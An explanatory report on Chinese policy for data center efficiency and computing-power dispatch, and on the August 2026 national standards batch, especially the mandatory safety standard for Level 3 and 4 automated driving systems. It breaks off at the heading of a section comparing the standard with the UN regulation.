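A data center's power usage effectiveness (PUE) is its total electricity use divided by the amount its computers use. If the computers use 10 million kilowatt-hours a year and the whole site uses 13.4 million, the PUE is 1.34, which was the official average for very large facilities at the end of 2025. The other 3.4 million kilowatt-hours go to cooling, lighting and losses in power equipment. The lowest possible PUE is 1.0. Lowering this site's PUE to 1.25 would save 0.9 million kilowatt-hours a year, about 7 percent of its total.

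Uptime Institute's *China: centralized rules for data center efficiency* (2025) lists the official targets:

- below 1.5 for existing data centers by the end of 2025
- below 1.3 for new large ones
- 1.25 or lower for new or retrofitted ones in the national hubs

The 1.34 average covers both old and new sites, so it can't show whether the newest sites meet their stricter limits. Provinces apply the targets when they approve and license projects. They can also offer cheaper electricity to efficient new sites and close old ones. Uptime warns that operators risk fines.

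Utilization data is valuable because PUE doesn't show how much work the computers do. It counts all the electricity that reaches a computer as useful, even if the computer is idle, so a site can have an excellent PUE and produce very little. Low use can also make PUE worse, because some of the cooling and power equipment runs regardless. Suppose that 2.4 million of the 3.4 million kilowatt-hours in the example are fixed and the owner installs only half the machines. The computers then use 5 million kilowatt-hours and the whole site uses 7.9 million, for a PUE of 1.58, which misses the 1.5 target that the same building would meet if it were full.

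Data centers use a growing share of China's electricity, and it is a large expense for them. Uptime cites International Energy Agency estimates that they used 100 terawatt-hours in 2024, about 1 percent of the country's total, and would use twice as much by 2027. Dagong Credit, a Chinese rating agency, quotes a forecast of more than 700 terawatt-hours in 2030, or 5.3 percent of the total, if AI grows explosively. Dagong also puts electricity at 60 to 70 percent of a data center's operating costs.

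### Coordinating computing with electricity

"Computing-electricity coordination" means planning data centers and power supply together, and adjusting one to the other as they run. In May 2026 four agencies, including the National Energy Administration and MIIT, issued a plan to locate computing hubs near large new-energy bases, as GMT8 Press' *Four departments* (2026) reported. A wind or solar farm can also supply a data center over its own line, which officials call direct green power. In a larger version, one operator balances generation, grid connection, storage and the data center's demand together.

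According to Dagong, China used 94.3 percent of its available wind power and 94.8 percent of its solar power in 2025, down from 95.9 and 96.8 percent a year earlier, so a larger share went to waste. A data center next to a wind farm can use some of that surplus, particularly if it can postpone jobs until the wind blows. In return, it gets cheap power that counts toward the requirement that new data centers in the hubs get more than 80 percent of their electricity from green sources. Dagong notes that the official wording of this requirement has hardened from "strive for" to "ensure".

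Planners need to know how much electricity data centers actually use. Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia, had 12.5 gigawatts of data center capacity operating or planned in June 2026, according to Huxiu's article on AI data centers, compared with about 1.2 gigawatts in operation in 2025. A grid company that builds for all 12.5 gigawatts will waste money if half the projects never open, but building for only 1.2 gigawatts will delay the projects that go ahead.

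### The State Council's instructions

The State Council discussed the computing network at a meeting on 11 September 2026. According to Xinhua's Chinese report, it called for stronger monitoring and dispatch of computing resources, more long-distance fiber, better coordination between the planning of computing and power facilities, and faster construction of direct green power projects. It also called for market mechanisms to play a larger part in matching supply with demand. Xinhua's English report, *Chinese premier chairs State Council executive meeting* (2026), mentions the coordination with electricity but not monitoring or dispatch.

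The published text sets a direction for ministries and provinces but includes no deadline, utilization target or penalty. The economist Zhu Keli, quoted in Xinhua's explainer, said joint planning and direct green power would lower the cost of energy, while monitoring and fiber would allow unified dispatch with little delay. Xinhua reported that a further State Council meeting on 16 October repeated the call to develop computing and electricity together, though the English text again did not mention monitoring.

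### The case for monitoring as a cure for waste

Officials and commentators rarely set out the whole argument, but it runs roughly like this:

1. Much of China's computing capacity is idle.
2. The state doesn't know exactly where.
3. If it knew, it could send work to the idle machines or stop projects that nobody needs.
4. Monitoring therefore reduces waste.

There is good evidence of idle capacity, but not of any precise national rate. MIIT acknowledges the problem. A translator's note to its *Notice of the Office of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology* (2025) explains that the ministry's slogan for the computing network includes reducing overcapacity at individual data centers.

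Rapid growth in demand for computing makes idle chips a greater loss to the country, but it does not necessarily put them to use. China's AI models processed more than 140 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) a day in March 2026, over 1,000 times as many as two years earlier, according to Science and Technology Daily's *Progress in Integrated Computing Network Construction* (2026). CAICT's 36.8 percent figure is for 2025, so some of the idle chips may have come into use since. But demand has concentrated on the best hardware. Economic Daily reported that one leading AI company had stopped taking new subscribers because it was close to its computing limit, and Huxiu describes Chinese firms renting capacity in Southeast Asia.

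Officials already knew which regions and types of owner had the most trouble with idle capacity, and the 2023 action plan directed them to monitor how full the racks were. The NDA may also have better data than it publishes. Gao Wen, director of the Pengcheng Laboratory, said in July 2026 that a real-time database supplied to the NDA showed the operating status of each center it covered, according to ITHome's *中国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS，算力设施整体上架率达71.4%* (2026). But officials have lacked details about which chips are free, for how long, and whether a given program can run on them.

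Local reporting could make that detail inaccurate. An official whose career benefits from a high PFLOPS figure has a motive to overstate capacity and, if Beijing starts to punish low utilization, to overstate utilization too. This motive doesn't prove that anyone has misreported. MIIT responded in January by ordering automated monitoring and data checks. Automation makes it harder to enter a false number, but it helps less against an operator who runs pointless calculations to keep the chips busy, since the software would record a real load.

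### Moving work to idle machines

Dispatch is the more ambitious remedy, and its most persistent obstacle is incompatible chips, which many centers mix. Chen Yili, CAICT's deputy chief engineer, described the goal at a conference in June 2025, saying that users of the planned national cloud would state how much computing and network capacity they wanted without needing to worry about the chips underneath. More than a year later, Guo wrote that linking different types of chip still caused a steep loss of efficiency, and that companies avoided second-tier brands because moving a model to them was expensive and risky. A monitoring system can direct a job away from an incompatible chip, but that chip then stays idle.

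Distance is another limit. The program's original target was a delay of no more than 20 milliseconds by 2025, and the project manager who spoke to Reuters said many western centers had missed it. Guo gives delays of up to 100 milliseconds between some regions and Shanghai. Part of the delay is unavoidable because light in a fiber covers only about 200 kilometers per millisecond. A signal from Shanghai to Ürümqi and back therefore needs at least 33 milliseconds, even in a straight line. Customers still pay for nearby data centers. *China's integrated computing network spurs new industrial opportunities* (Xiong, 2026) reports that 36 have been built in Langfang, an hour's drive from Beijing.

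The official answer is to move only work that can tolerate delay and to speed up the lines for the rest. MIIT says that builders have completed more than 70 high-capacity routes in two years and that network performance between the hubs concerned has improved by 10 percent. How much can move depends on the kind of work. The west has 32.6 percent of national intelligent computing power but, by the market estimates that Guo cites, only 11 percent of demand. The east has 55.9 percent of the capacity and 74 percent of demand. Training accounts for about a quarter of intelligent computing. If that share is the same everywhere, the east's training work is roughly 18 percent of national demand. Moving it would nearly fill the west's surplus of 22 points, so delay alone would not make the plan unworkable.

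The condition of the western sites is a bigger problem. CAICT's report says that training a large general model takes a cluster of about 10,000 high-end chips. Smaller centers can train or adapt small models and run inference, but users often want inference done nearby. According to Guancha, 1,000 badly connected chips can be less effective than 200 well-tuned ones. Some projects need technical expertise rather than better dispatch. Economic Daily describes projects whose own staff didn't understand the underlying software, and where utilization rose above 80 percent only after engineers from the original supplier came in to help.

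Data center owners also can't be sure of being paid for outside jobs, because dispatch between different owners still lacks trusted metering and settlement, according to Economic Daily. Some governments are going ahead anyway. Chongqing's city government (2026) plans to use data centers in Xinjiang and to have 100,000 PFLOPS available for dispatch by 2027, nearly as much as the NDA's platform had for the whole country at the end of 2025.

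Dispatching jobs to idle machines may not save electricity, even when it works. Older chips usually need more power for the same calculation, so running a job on them can use more electricity than running it on new ones. Dispatch does save capital, because the country can put off buying more machines.

### Stopping bad projects

Monitoring is easier to justify as a check on new construction. The 2023 action plan called for closer examination of proposed projects in areas where less than half the rack space was full. That test is easy to pass, since the national average is now 71.4 percent and a developer can fill racks with machines that nobody uses. Readings from the chips would be a much better test because they measure whether the machines are being used.

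According to Reuters, the NDRC's 2025 assessment tightened scrutiny of projects planned after 20 March of that year and barred local governments from small computing projects. A person familiar with the matter said the NDRC wanted to require a signed agreement to buy the computing power and a minimum utilization rate. Officials can check an agreement on paper, but to check utilization they need reliable readings from data centers already in operation, which the national platforms could provide. In CCTV's *国常会最新部署算力网建设* (2026), an explainer on the September meeting, Zhu Keli grouped monitoring with project approval and energy reviews as ways to direct investment toward real demand.

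Still, this control worked to some extent before national monitoring existed. Most of the cancellations Reuters counted came before either platform covered the country, and local governments' worries about returns were apparently enough to stop the projects. The NDRC also says it doesn't want to plan everything. Its spokesperson Li Chao said in June 2026 that market forces would play the decisive role in the computing network (Zhang, 2026, *China to accelerate construction of computing power network*). Market forces would let badly chosen data centers fail, but the local governments that financed them may resist this.

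Monitoring can therefore reduce waste mainly where someone acts on the readings, and it is more reliable for preventing unnecessary new data centers than for putting underused ones to work. Economic Daily supports bringing all existing centers into a unified dispatch system as a short-term step. In the medium term, it calls for developers to secure customers before they build and for governments to subsidize users instead of builders. In the long term, it calls for better software for Chinese chips.

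## What the 338 national standards are and whom they bind

Most of the 338 national standards that SAMR announced in August 2026 are unrelated to computing. A technical standard sets requirements for a product or service, or a common way to name, measure or test something. One of the 338 gives the dimensions of screw-type lamp caps, so that a bulb from one factory fits a lamp from another. Another defines the terms that makers of AI medical devices should use. Only 15 are mandatory, and the rest are recommended.

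### The types of standard

The *Standardization Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) divides standards into five types according to who issues them. National standards are either mandatory or recommended, so there are six categories in practice.

| Type | Code | Who issues it | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory national | GB | The State Council, or a body it authorizes | Binding |
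| Recommended national | GB/T | The Standardization Administration | Voluntary |
| Industry | Varies, such as YD/T for communications | The ministry in charge | Voluntary |
| Local | DB and a regional number | Provincial and some city regulators | Voluntary |
| Association | T | Trade associations and similar bodies | Voluntary, or as members agree |
| Enterprise | Q | The company itself | Binding on the company once it declares the standard |

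Below these are national guidance documents (GB/Z), which only give advice.

One technology can have national, industry and local standards. Automated driving has a mandatory national safety standard. In November 2026 MIIT published industry standards for the roadside computing devices that cities install, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an online guide whose compiler prepared it with language models and worked with experts in China to verify it. Shanghai's market regulator approved a local standard for road facilities that support automated driving (上海市市场监督管理局, 2025).

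The law reserves mandatory standards for a few purposes: health, the safety of people and property, national security, the environment, and the "basic needs" of economic and social management. "Basic needs" is vague enough to cover a great deal. No other type of standard may set lower requirements than a mandatory standard on the same point.

Nobody may make, sell, import or provide a product or service that fails a mandatory standard. The rule applies to foreign companies that sell in China as well as to Chinese ones. Violators face penalties under other laws, such as the product quality law, and an entry in their official credit record. In serious cases they can face criminal charges. The technical requirements for exports follow the contract with the buyer, so this law wouldn't stop a Chinese carmaker from exporting a car that it couldn't sell in China.

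### From proposal to entry into force

Ministries usually propose projects to write mandatory standards, but companies and individual citizens can also suggest them. The Standardization Administration checks that the law allows a mandatory standard on the subject, and then the ministry in charge organizes the drafting, collects comments and arranges a technical review. The administration also gives the standard its number and notifies other countries.

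Standards projects start in large groups. In one notice, the Standardization Administration (国家标准委, 2026) assigned 29 projects for mandatory standards to ministries and technical committees. The notice is named after one on basic safety requirements for applications of AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. That standard would probably matter more to AI developers than anything in the August batch, but it is still only planned. In a separate notice, the administration started 397 projects for recommended standards, 300 for new standards and 97 for revisions.

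China is replacing its recommended 2024 standard for automated driving with a mandatory one based on it. MIIT, the ministry in charge, published a near-final "draft for approval" on 17 June 2026 and accepted comments until 24 June, according to Lexis China's *MIIT Seeks Comments on Intelligent and Connected Vehicle* (2026). Changes include a different scope and a new title that makes clear the standard concerns safety. The one-week comment period was short, but it came at the end of the process. MIIT allowed 60 days in the autumn for comments on earlier drafts of five other mandatory vehicle standards.

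SAMR and the Standardization Administration approved the driving standard on 30 July, and MIIT announced it on 4 August. It takes effect on 1 July 2027 (Xinhua, *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems*, 2026), so carmakers have 11 months to prepare. The law requires the government to publish the text of every mandatory standard free of charge, but only encourages free publication of recommended standards.

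Recommended standards follow a similar path, except that a technical committee of interested parties drafts them and the Standardization Administration can issue them itself. Agencies should normally review each of their standards within five years. A review can leave a standard unchanged, and some last for decades. The August batch, for example, replaced a 1981 standard for Xinjiang fine-wool sheep.

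### What the August batch contains

Mandatory standards make up 4.4 percent of the batch. The announcement, which 第一财经 carried in full, groups some of the 338 standards and gives the number in most groups. It gives no numbers for displays or optical components, so the figures below for those two groups come from the official list of titles.

| Group named in the announcement | Standards |
|---|---|
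| Machinery, including vibration, pneumatics and hydraulics | 42 |
| Metals and other materials | 38 |
| Lifts and pressure equipment | 15 |
| Ships | 14 |
| Optical components | 6 |
| Displays | 5 |
| Fuels for vehicles and ships | 4 |
| Safety management in small companies and other organizations | 2 |
| AI medical devices | 1 |
| Automated driving | 1 |
| Welding machines | 1 |
| Shared bicycles | 1 |

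The announcement lists high technology first, but that section has only 12 standards, one on AI medical devices and the rest on displays and optical components. SAMR put the automated driving standard under "daily life", a category that also includes shared bicycles.

The groups add up to 130, which leaves 208 standards that the announcement doesn't describe. Most of them appear in the official notice of the recommended standards, *关于批准发布《船用外螺纹青铜截止阀》等323项推荐性国家标准和7项推荐性国家标准修改单的公告* (2026), from SAMR (国家市场监督管理总局). The standard named in the title is for a bronze valve used on ships. Fourteen of the 323 concern lamp caps, lampholders and the gauges for checking them. Others cover men's suits, stainless steel taps, three kinds of baijiu (Chinese grain spirit) and the naming of whole-grain foods.

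Only one of the 323 titles, a terminology standard for medical devices, contains the words "artificial intelligence". Three others have some connection to AI. They cover a machine that uses a camera to check pressure gauges, liquid cooling for data centers, and the registration of data from industrial networks. Counting the automated driving standard along with the medical one, two of the 338 standards (0.6 percent) are directly about AI.

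A looser definition of advanced technology raises the share only slightly, to about 45 of 323, or one in seven. That count includes the displays, the optical components and the four titles related to AI, plus 16 standards on semiconductors and microelectronic devices, six on metal 3D printing, and several on data storage, network cabling and other information technology. One of the 16 covers the vertical connections inside stacked chips, which AI processors depend on for fast memory. Most of the batch covers ordinary industrial goods.

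About 169 of the recommended standards, just over half, replace older versions. Most take effect on 1 February 2027, and the medical terminology follows on 1 August.

That notice does not list the 15 mandatory standards. The announcement identifies six of them: four on fuels, one on welding machines and one on automated driving. One of the other nine could also concern AI, but SAMR would probably have mentioned it, given how prominently it presented a list of medical terms. As far as is known, the only new binding rules on AI in the batch apply to companies that make passenger or goods vehicles with Level 3 or 4 automated driving, where the system drives under certain conditions. The standards named place no new duty on companies that train chatbots.

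### How August compares with other months

SAMR approves national standards in batches of several hundred, and the August batch was smaller than average. The announcements in July, August and September all had the same headline, "SAMR approves and issues a batch of important national standards".

| Announced in 2026 | Total | Mandatory | Recommended | On AI and related subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
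| 16 July | 508 | Not in the total | 508 | 7, including robots and smart factories |
| 10 August | 338 | 15 | 323 | 2, on medical terms and automated driving |
| 10 September | 298 | 27 | 271 | 47, including voice interaction and smart services |
| 23 October | 515 | 10 | 466 | 16, including humanoid and industrial robots |

The four batches contain 1,659 documents, or about 415 a month. SAMR had already approved 375 recommended standards in May in a single notice, 国家市场监督管理总局's *关于批准发布《印刷、书写和绘图用纸幅面尺寸》等375项推荐性国家标准和5项推荐性国家标准修改单的公告* (2026).

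The totals cover slightly different categories of document. October's includes 39 guidance documents, according to 钛媒体, while July's appears to leave out mandatory standards. SAMR's July announcement mentions 14 mandatory limits on water use in the Yellow River basin, but the official notice, 国家市场监督管理总局's *关于批准发布《优质碳素结构钢热轧钢板和钢带》等508项推荐性国家标准和1项推荐性国家标准修改单的公告* (2026), describes all 508 standards as recommended, so the full July total is probably at least 522.

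The numbers for AI are only a rough guide, because SAMR chooses its own headings and changes them from month to month. The 47 in September include standards for voice assistants and "smart" services, and according to CCTV they apply to electricity, ports, oil and the home. Still, August had the least on AI. One in 169 of its standards came under that heading, compared with about one in six in September. October's batch also had seven standards on computing, some of them for clusters of AI chips, and its AI group included standards on the safety of AI systems.

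In October, 第一财经 also reported mandatory standards on the security of the location and time data that connected cars collect. The government had issued two standards on that subject on 28 September, almost four weeks before the announcement. The dates in the news are therefore later than the legal ones, as they were in August, when the announcement came 11 days after approval.

### MIIT's "nearly 200" AI standards

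Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026) reports that MIIT's vice minister Xin Guobin gave that figure at a press conference on 26 August. It is a running total for AI alone over several years, so it is not a part of the 338, which are all the standards, whatever their subject, in the single batch that SAMR announced 16 days earlier.

The two agencies probably also count different types of standard. MIIT issues many industry standards, which SAMR's batches don't include. One MIIT notice of November 2026 had at least 779 entries, judging by the item numbers in *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*. A plan that MIIT and three other agencies adopted in 2024 counted the two types together, calling for more than 50 new national and industry standards on AI by 2026, according to *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2025),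 a translation from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University.

The plan defines the field broadly, from terminology, chips and data centers to robots, smart vehicles, health care, education and farming. Both of August's AI standards would fit that definition, so they may be among MIIT's 200. Because Xinhua's report doesn't explain what makes a standard "key" or when the count began, it is unclear from the figure whether the ministry met its target of 50.

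### How a recommended standard can bind

Companies often have to follow a recommended standard even though the Standardization Law doesn't require it.

A manufacturer can choose not to adopt a recommended standard, but the law makes the standard binding once the manufacturer declares it. Every company must publish the numbers and titles of the standards it follows, and its products must then meet them. If they don't, the company is liable to its customers as if it had broken a mandatory standard, although the administrative penalties for mandatory standards don't apply.

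A standard can also become binding through a contract, if a buyer writes it into a purchase agreement or makes it a condition of a tender. For a company that sells mainly to state hospitals or power companies, a condition that all of them use is almost the same as a law. Standards can apply even if the contract doesn't mention them. Under Article 511 of China's Civil Code, if the parties haven't agreed on quality and can't settle the point afterward, the mandatory national standard applies. If there isn't one, the recommended national standard applies, and if there is neither, the industry standard does. In a dispute over a vaguely worded order for steel pipe, a court can therefore hold the seller to a recommended national standard (GB/T) that neither side mentioned.

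Regulators can also build a recommended standard into a binding rule, as they have done for automated driving. The 2026 mandatory standard applies to vehicles with Level 3 and Level 4 systems, and those levels are defined in GB/T 40429-2021, a recommended standard. No law requires carmakers to adopt GB/T 40429 for its own sake, but they must use its definitions to determine whether the mandatory standard covers a particular model, and so whether they may sell that model after July 2027. The new AI medical device terms could acquire legal weight in the same way if the drug and device regulator uses them in its approval rules.

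In product approval generally, following a recommended standard tends to be the easiest way to satisfy an examiner. A company that tests its product by the standard method only has to show the result, while one that uses a different method also has to show that the method is sound. Courts can also treat a standard as evidence, though not conclusive evidence, of what a careful manufacturer would have done.

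Finally, the government can make a recommended standard mandatory. The driving standard went from recommended to mandatory in two years, and in October 2026 MIIT proposed the same change for a 2024 standard on vehicle data. Companies that expect such a change have a reason to comply early, since redesigning a product later would cost more.

### Faster adoption or an advantage for insiders

The usual argument for standards is that they help a technology spread. Because lamp caps have standard sizes, nobody has to check whether a bulb and a lamp come from the same maker, and small factories can sell bulbs for other companies' lamps. China's 2024 AI plan applies this idea to computing by calling for common programming interfaces for AI chips and rules on how chips and software work together. If these succeeded, they would make it easier to move a program from one brand of chip to another. The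 difficulty of doing so now discourages companies from using lesser-known Chinese brands. TechNode makes a similar point about the driving standard, which gives carmakers and their suppliers a common set of requirements.

The evidence for this is better for lamps than for AI. The 2024 plan asserts that standards promote innovation and growth, but its targets are more than 50 new standards and more than 1,000 companies promoting them. Meeting either target would not show that anyone had adopted a technology sooner. Standards can also be set too early. If a committee settles on an interface while engineers are still finding better ones, companies may spend years supporting a worse one.

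The opposing argument is that companies that write standards can shape them to suit their own products. The law tries to prevent this by requiring broad representation on the committees and forbidding anyone to use standards to restrict competition. But drafting takes expert time, which large companies can spare more easily. Some governments pay for this work. In Fujian, the provincial market regulator offers subsidies to companies, universities and associations that have helped to write national standards. The subsidies can bring in smaller participants, but they also reward writing standards whether or not an industry needs them.

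The problem is more serious with association standards. A Shenzhen list of projects for 2026 names a drafting organization for each standard and an association that will publish it. The city's power supply company is to draft the rules for connecting virtual power plants to the grid. A virtual power plant is a business that combines many small batteries and flexible users and trades their electricity. The power supply company knows the subject best, but it has an interest in how easily such businesses can connect. The list doesn't show that the company has misused its position, and the standard will be voluntary, at least formally.

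SAMR's own statements are the best evidence on whether standards favor Chinese firms. In its August announcement, SAMR said that the 38 standards on materials would support "domestic substitution" of key materials, meaning replacing imports with Chinese products. In July it stated a similar purpose for 73 standards on metals, and in September it linked standards on semiconductors to self-reliance in technology.

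A national standard can favor domestic firms without excluding foreign ones. For example, an aircraft parts maker might buy a high-temperature alloy from a foreign supplier because it trusts the brand. Once a national standard specifies what the alloy must contain and how to test it, the buyer can accept a cheaper Chinese alloy that passes the same tests. The foreign supplier can still compete, but its reputation gives it less of an advantage. This benefits buyers as well as Chinese producers. The standard would be protectionist in a stricter sense if it demanded something that only Chinese products had, but the titles in the August list don't suggest this. Many of the listed standards, including those on lamp caps, optical connectors and microelectronic devices, cover subjects on which the International Electrotechnical Commission has long published its own standards, and the Standardization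 Law encourages China to adopt international standards where they suit its conditions.

Mandatory standards are riskier for newcomers than voluntary ones because newcomers can't ignore them. The driving standard requires manufacturers to run simulations, tests on closed tracks and tests on public roads, and to manage safety throughout a product's life. A start-up with one model can't spread the cost of this work over many cars the way a company with a large fleet of test vehicles can.

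## What the automated driving and AI medical device standards require

The August batch includes two AI standards, and only the one on driving can keep a product off the market. That standard, GB 44721-2026, covers safety requirements for automated driving systems. It specifies what a self-driving car must be able to do and how its maker must prove it. The other standard defines terms for AI medical devices.

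### Which cars the driving standard covers

China sorts driving automation into levels by how much of the driving the system does, including steering, braking and watching the road. The levels roughly match those of SAE, a US engineering society. At Level 2, the system only assists, and the driver remains in charge. A Level 3 system does all the driving under conditions its maker has specified, such as motorways in dry weather, but the person in the driver's seat has to be able to take over when alerted. A Level 4 system also drives under specified conditions, but it has to handle problems without human help. Sun Hang, chief engineer of an automotive standards institute, who helped draft the standard, told Xinhua that Level 4 doesn't rely on a driver in the car as a backup. *China drafts new safety standards for autonomous driving systems* (2026) explains that Level 5, which the standard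 doesn't cover, would work in all conditions.

GB 44721 covers Levels 3 and 4 in passenger and goods vehicles but excludes automated parking, for which MIIT published a separate draft mandatory standard in October. Level 2 has its own standard, GB 47955-2026, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*. For now, GB 44721 applies to few private cars, because only two Level 3 models received permission in 2025, both with conditions. China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026) cited experts who called China's first step into Level 3 a controlled experiment for collecting data and refining the rules.

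New models must comply from 1 July 2027. The June draft gave already approved models about another year, but accounts differ by a month. *China Unveils Mandatory ADS Safety Standards, Aligning with UN Global Tech Regulation* (2026), by SESEC, a European office that follows Chinese standards, described a 13-month grace period, which would end on 1 August 2028. Ian (2026) wrote in *Lidar mandate in China's first L3/L4 self-driving standard for 2027 debunked* that the rules would apply to these models from the 13th month, which begins on 1 July 2028. MIIT's announcement of the final standard doesn't mention a transition period.

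### Safety management

Manufacturers have to meet requirements for the company as a whole as well as for each model. MIIT's announcement, translated in Zhitong Finance's *The mandatory national standard "Safety Requirements for Autonomous Driving Systems"*, groups the company requirements under safety policy, risk management, safety assurance and safety improvement. Roughly, a company has to decide who is responsible for safety, look for hazards, check that its precautions work and learn from what goes wrong. These duties cover design, production and the years after sale. Xiao and Ge (2026), in *China Unveils First Mandatory Standards for L3, L4 Autonomous Driving*, add that the duties extend to software updates, accident response and risks from suppliers, and that regulators can review a company's system periodically.

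Under the new standard, regulators inspect the carmaker's process for checking software updates as well as the car itself. This makes sense because a model may run different software months after it passes its tests, and nobody can repeat the whole approval for every update. According to Internet Info Agency (2026), some carmakers sent out updates without validating them sufficiently while the rules were voluntary.

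### The safety case

Before a new model goes on sale, its maker must give regulators what engineers call a safety case, a file of documents containing claims that the system is safe, arguments for those claims and evidence for the arguments. The file describes the system's functions and architecture, identifies the risks and explains how the maker has reduced them. A 17-page appendix specifies the contents.

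For example, suppose the maker of a Level 3 system claims its car will always stop before hitting a stationary obstacle in its lane. The argument is that the sensors detect the obstacle from 60 meters away, the computer takes half a second to react, and the brakes then slow the car by 6 meters per second every second. At a speed of *v* meters per second, the car covers 0.5*v* meters before it brakes and *v*²/12 meters while braking. The total reaches 60 meters at 24 meters per second, or about 86 kilometers per hour, so the claim holds only if the system never drives faster than that. The evidence would include measurements of the sensors' range at night and in rain, and of the brakes on wet roads.

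The numbers are invented, but the earlier consultation draft contained a rule of this type. It tied the speed of Level 3 systems to how far the car could perceive and how hard it could brake, according to *China Moves Toward Nationwide Autonomous Vehicle Regulation* (2026), an analysis by the US law firm Sidley.

According to Ian, a maker can't replace this argument with the number of kilometers driven in tests or cities covered. Distance alone is weak evidence because serious crashes are rare. If attentive drivers had one serious crash every 10 million kilometers, a system would have to drive about 30 million kilometers without a serious crash to show, with 95 percent confidence, that its rate was no higher. A major software update would cast doubt on much of that evidence.

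### Driving behavior

The system must be at least as safe as a qualified, attentive driver, and it must not create unreasonable risks for its users or anyone else on the road. This is stricter than requiring it to match the average driver, because many crashes involve people who are tired, drunk or looking at a phone. A plan that nine agencies issued in September goes further, aiming for automated vehicles to be substantially safer than human drivers by 2030.

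The consultation draft gave more detail on how the car should behave, according to Sidley. In normal driving, the system must not cause a collision and must obey traffic law. If a crash still happens, the system must reduce its severity and stop afterward. An appendix on Level 3 systems for motorways and urban expressways requires the car to keep within its lane, avoid crossing lane markings unnecessarily and detect vehicles beside it.

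A separate appendix covers Level 4, including how the car plans its path and what remote help it can get. Remote staff may assist after a collision or a malfunction, for example, or when a passenger asks, but they may not drive for the system. Without this limit, a company could present a robotaxi as Level 4 while remote staff handled difficult situations. TechNode reports that the final text also covers remote assistance.

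### Handover and the fallback maneuver

The system must start and stop safely and clearly show whether it is ready, active or switching off. A Level 3 car must also check that the driver can take over. According to Xinhua, which gave the most precise figures available on the final standard, the car must detect whether the driver is in the seat and wearing a seat belt, and judge the driver's condition from at least two signs, such as closed eyes or a lowered head. Each judgment must take no more than 30 seconds.

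To help drivers understand their role, manufacturers must explain the system's automation level, abilities and limits in the manual. They can also explain these on websites and the car's display.

If the driver doesn't take over, or the system can't continue for some other reason, the car performs a minimal risk maneuver. Sun said a Level 3 car should aim to move to the side of the road, out of the way of traffic, and stop. A Level 4 car should reach a safe area where it doesn't obstruct traffic, which Sun called a higher requirement.

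Suppose a Level 3 car is traveling at 80 kilometers per hour in the middle lane of an urban expressway. Its system can drive only on expressways, the expressway is about to end, and the driver has fallen asleep.

1. **Before the request.** The car is already monitoring the seat, the belt and the driver's condition. With a limit of 30 seconds per judgment, it should notice fairly soon that the driver's eyes have closed.
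2. **The request.** The car signals that the driver must take over. It continues to steer, brake and watch the road in the meantime.
3. **The wait.** The driver doesn't respond. The published summaries of the standard don't specify how long the car must wait. UN Regulation No. 157, a rule for automated lane keeping that the Chinese drafts used as a reference, sets a minimum of 10 seconds unless there is a severe failure. At this speed, the car would cover about 220 meters in that time.
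4. **The maneuver.** The car changes lanes when it is safe to do so, pulls over and stops. The consultation draft explicitly required the ability to change lanes in this situation. Braking gently, by 2 meters per second every second, would take another 11 seconds and about 120 meters.
5. **After the stop.** The car remains stationary at the roadside. Its data recorder should show that the system asked the driver to take over and that no one responded.

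The maneuver is meant to bring the car to the roadside, but this may not always be possible. In a tunnel without a shoulder, for instance, even a perfect system may have to stop in a lane.

Ji Xuehong, who directs a research center on the car industry at North China University of Technology, told Economic Information Daily (*适用于L3级和L4级 自动驾驶系统安全要求国标发布*, 2026) that the standard also settles who is responsible for a crash. On his reading, the company is responsible for accidents the car causes within its operating range, but the driver becomes responsible if they don't take over within 10 seconds of a request to do so.

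This is doubtful, because none of the other published accounts of the standard, including MIIT's, mentions such a rule, and a technical standard would be an odd place for one. Ten seconds could be the wait before the fallback maneuver, as in the UN regulation. The Supreme People's Court gave courts different guidance in September, telling them to determine compensation under the Civil Code and the traffic safety law and to allow claims against the maker if a defect caused the crash. A draft revision of the traffic law would also make the manufacturer or importer responsible for traffic violations while the system is active, and the system is still active when the car is pulling over because its driver hasn't responded.

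### Data recording

The recorder has its own mandatory standard, GB 44497-2024, in force since January 2026. Like an aircraft's black box, the recorder helps investigators reconstruct what happened. Ordinary crash recorders in cars store data about the collision itself, while this one also stores data about the automated driving, so it can help show whether the system or the person was in control. A consultation draft of the standard covered which data to record, how to store and read them, how to protect them from tampering and how well the device must survive a crash.

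The Supreme People's Court's guidance allows courts to order manufacturers and other data holders to hand over true and complete records when the courts need them to find the cause of a crash. The draft traffic law would give the police similar access. Xinhua reported in August that MIIT also plans a supporting standard for exchanging and managing data on safety incidents.

### How inspectors test a model

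Approval involves three checks. Inspectors review the company's safety management and then its safety file, and finally an independent testing organization tests the car. MIIT calls the car tests "confirmatory tests" because they are supposed to confirm what the company has already shown through its own simulations, track tests and road tests.

The testers use three recommended national standards:

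| Type of test | Standard | What it is good for |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | GB/T 47025 | Many variations of a scene, including ones too dangerous to stage |
| Track | GB/T 41798 | Staged events that testers can repeat exactly |
| Public road | GB/T 44719 | Ordinary traffic, with events nobody planned |

Most of the detailed pass criteria are in test standards such as GB/T 41798-2022, which covers track tests. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2024) explain in *GB/T 41798-2022《智能网联汽车 自动驾驶功能场地试验方法及要求》国家标准解读* that this standard specifies the test procedure, methods and conditions for passing. A car could therefore meet every general requirement in GB 44721 on paper and still fail because it braked too late for a dummy on the track.

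Under the consultation draft, testing also had to cover system failures, complex traffic and vulnerable road users such as pedestrians. The scenarios include electric bicycles, which is sensible in China, where they are common, fast and quiet. A system trained mainly on roads without them could misjudge their speed.

Automated vehicles may also be tested on whether they obey traffic rules. In September the authorities published a draft mandatory standard for these checks. The draft traffic law would require every new automated model to pass such a check before it could enter production or be imported.

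Pony.ai, a robotaxi company, told Economic Information Daily that the standard begins a stage of large-scale market entry for Level 4. A company with an approved model must also meet the conditions of each city where it runs a robotaxi service. Shanghai's rules for tests and demonstrations, in force since 30 October, require one remote safety officer per vehicle unless the city approves a lower ratio, down to one officer for three vehicles. If a driverless vehicle becomes stuck, the company has to send someone to it within 15 minutes.

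### How the standard compares with the UN regulation

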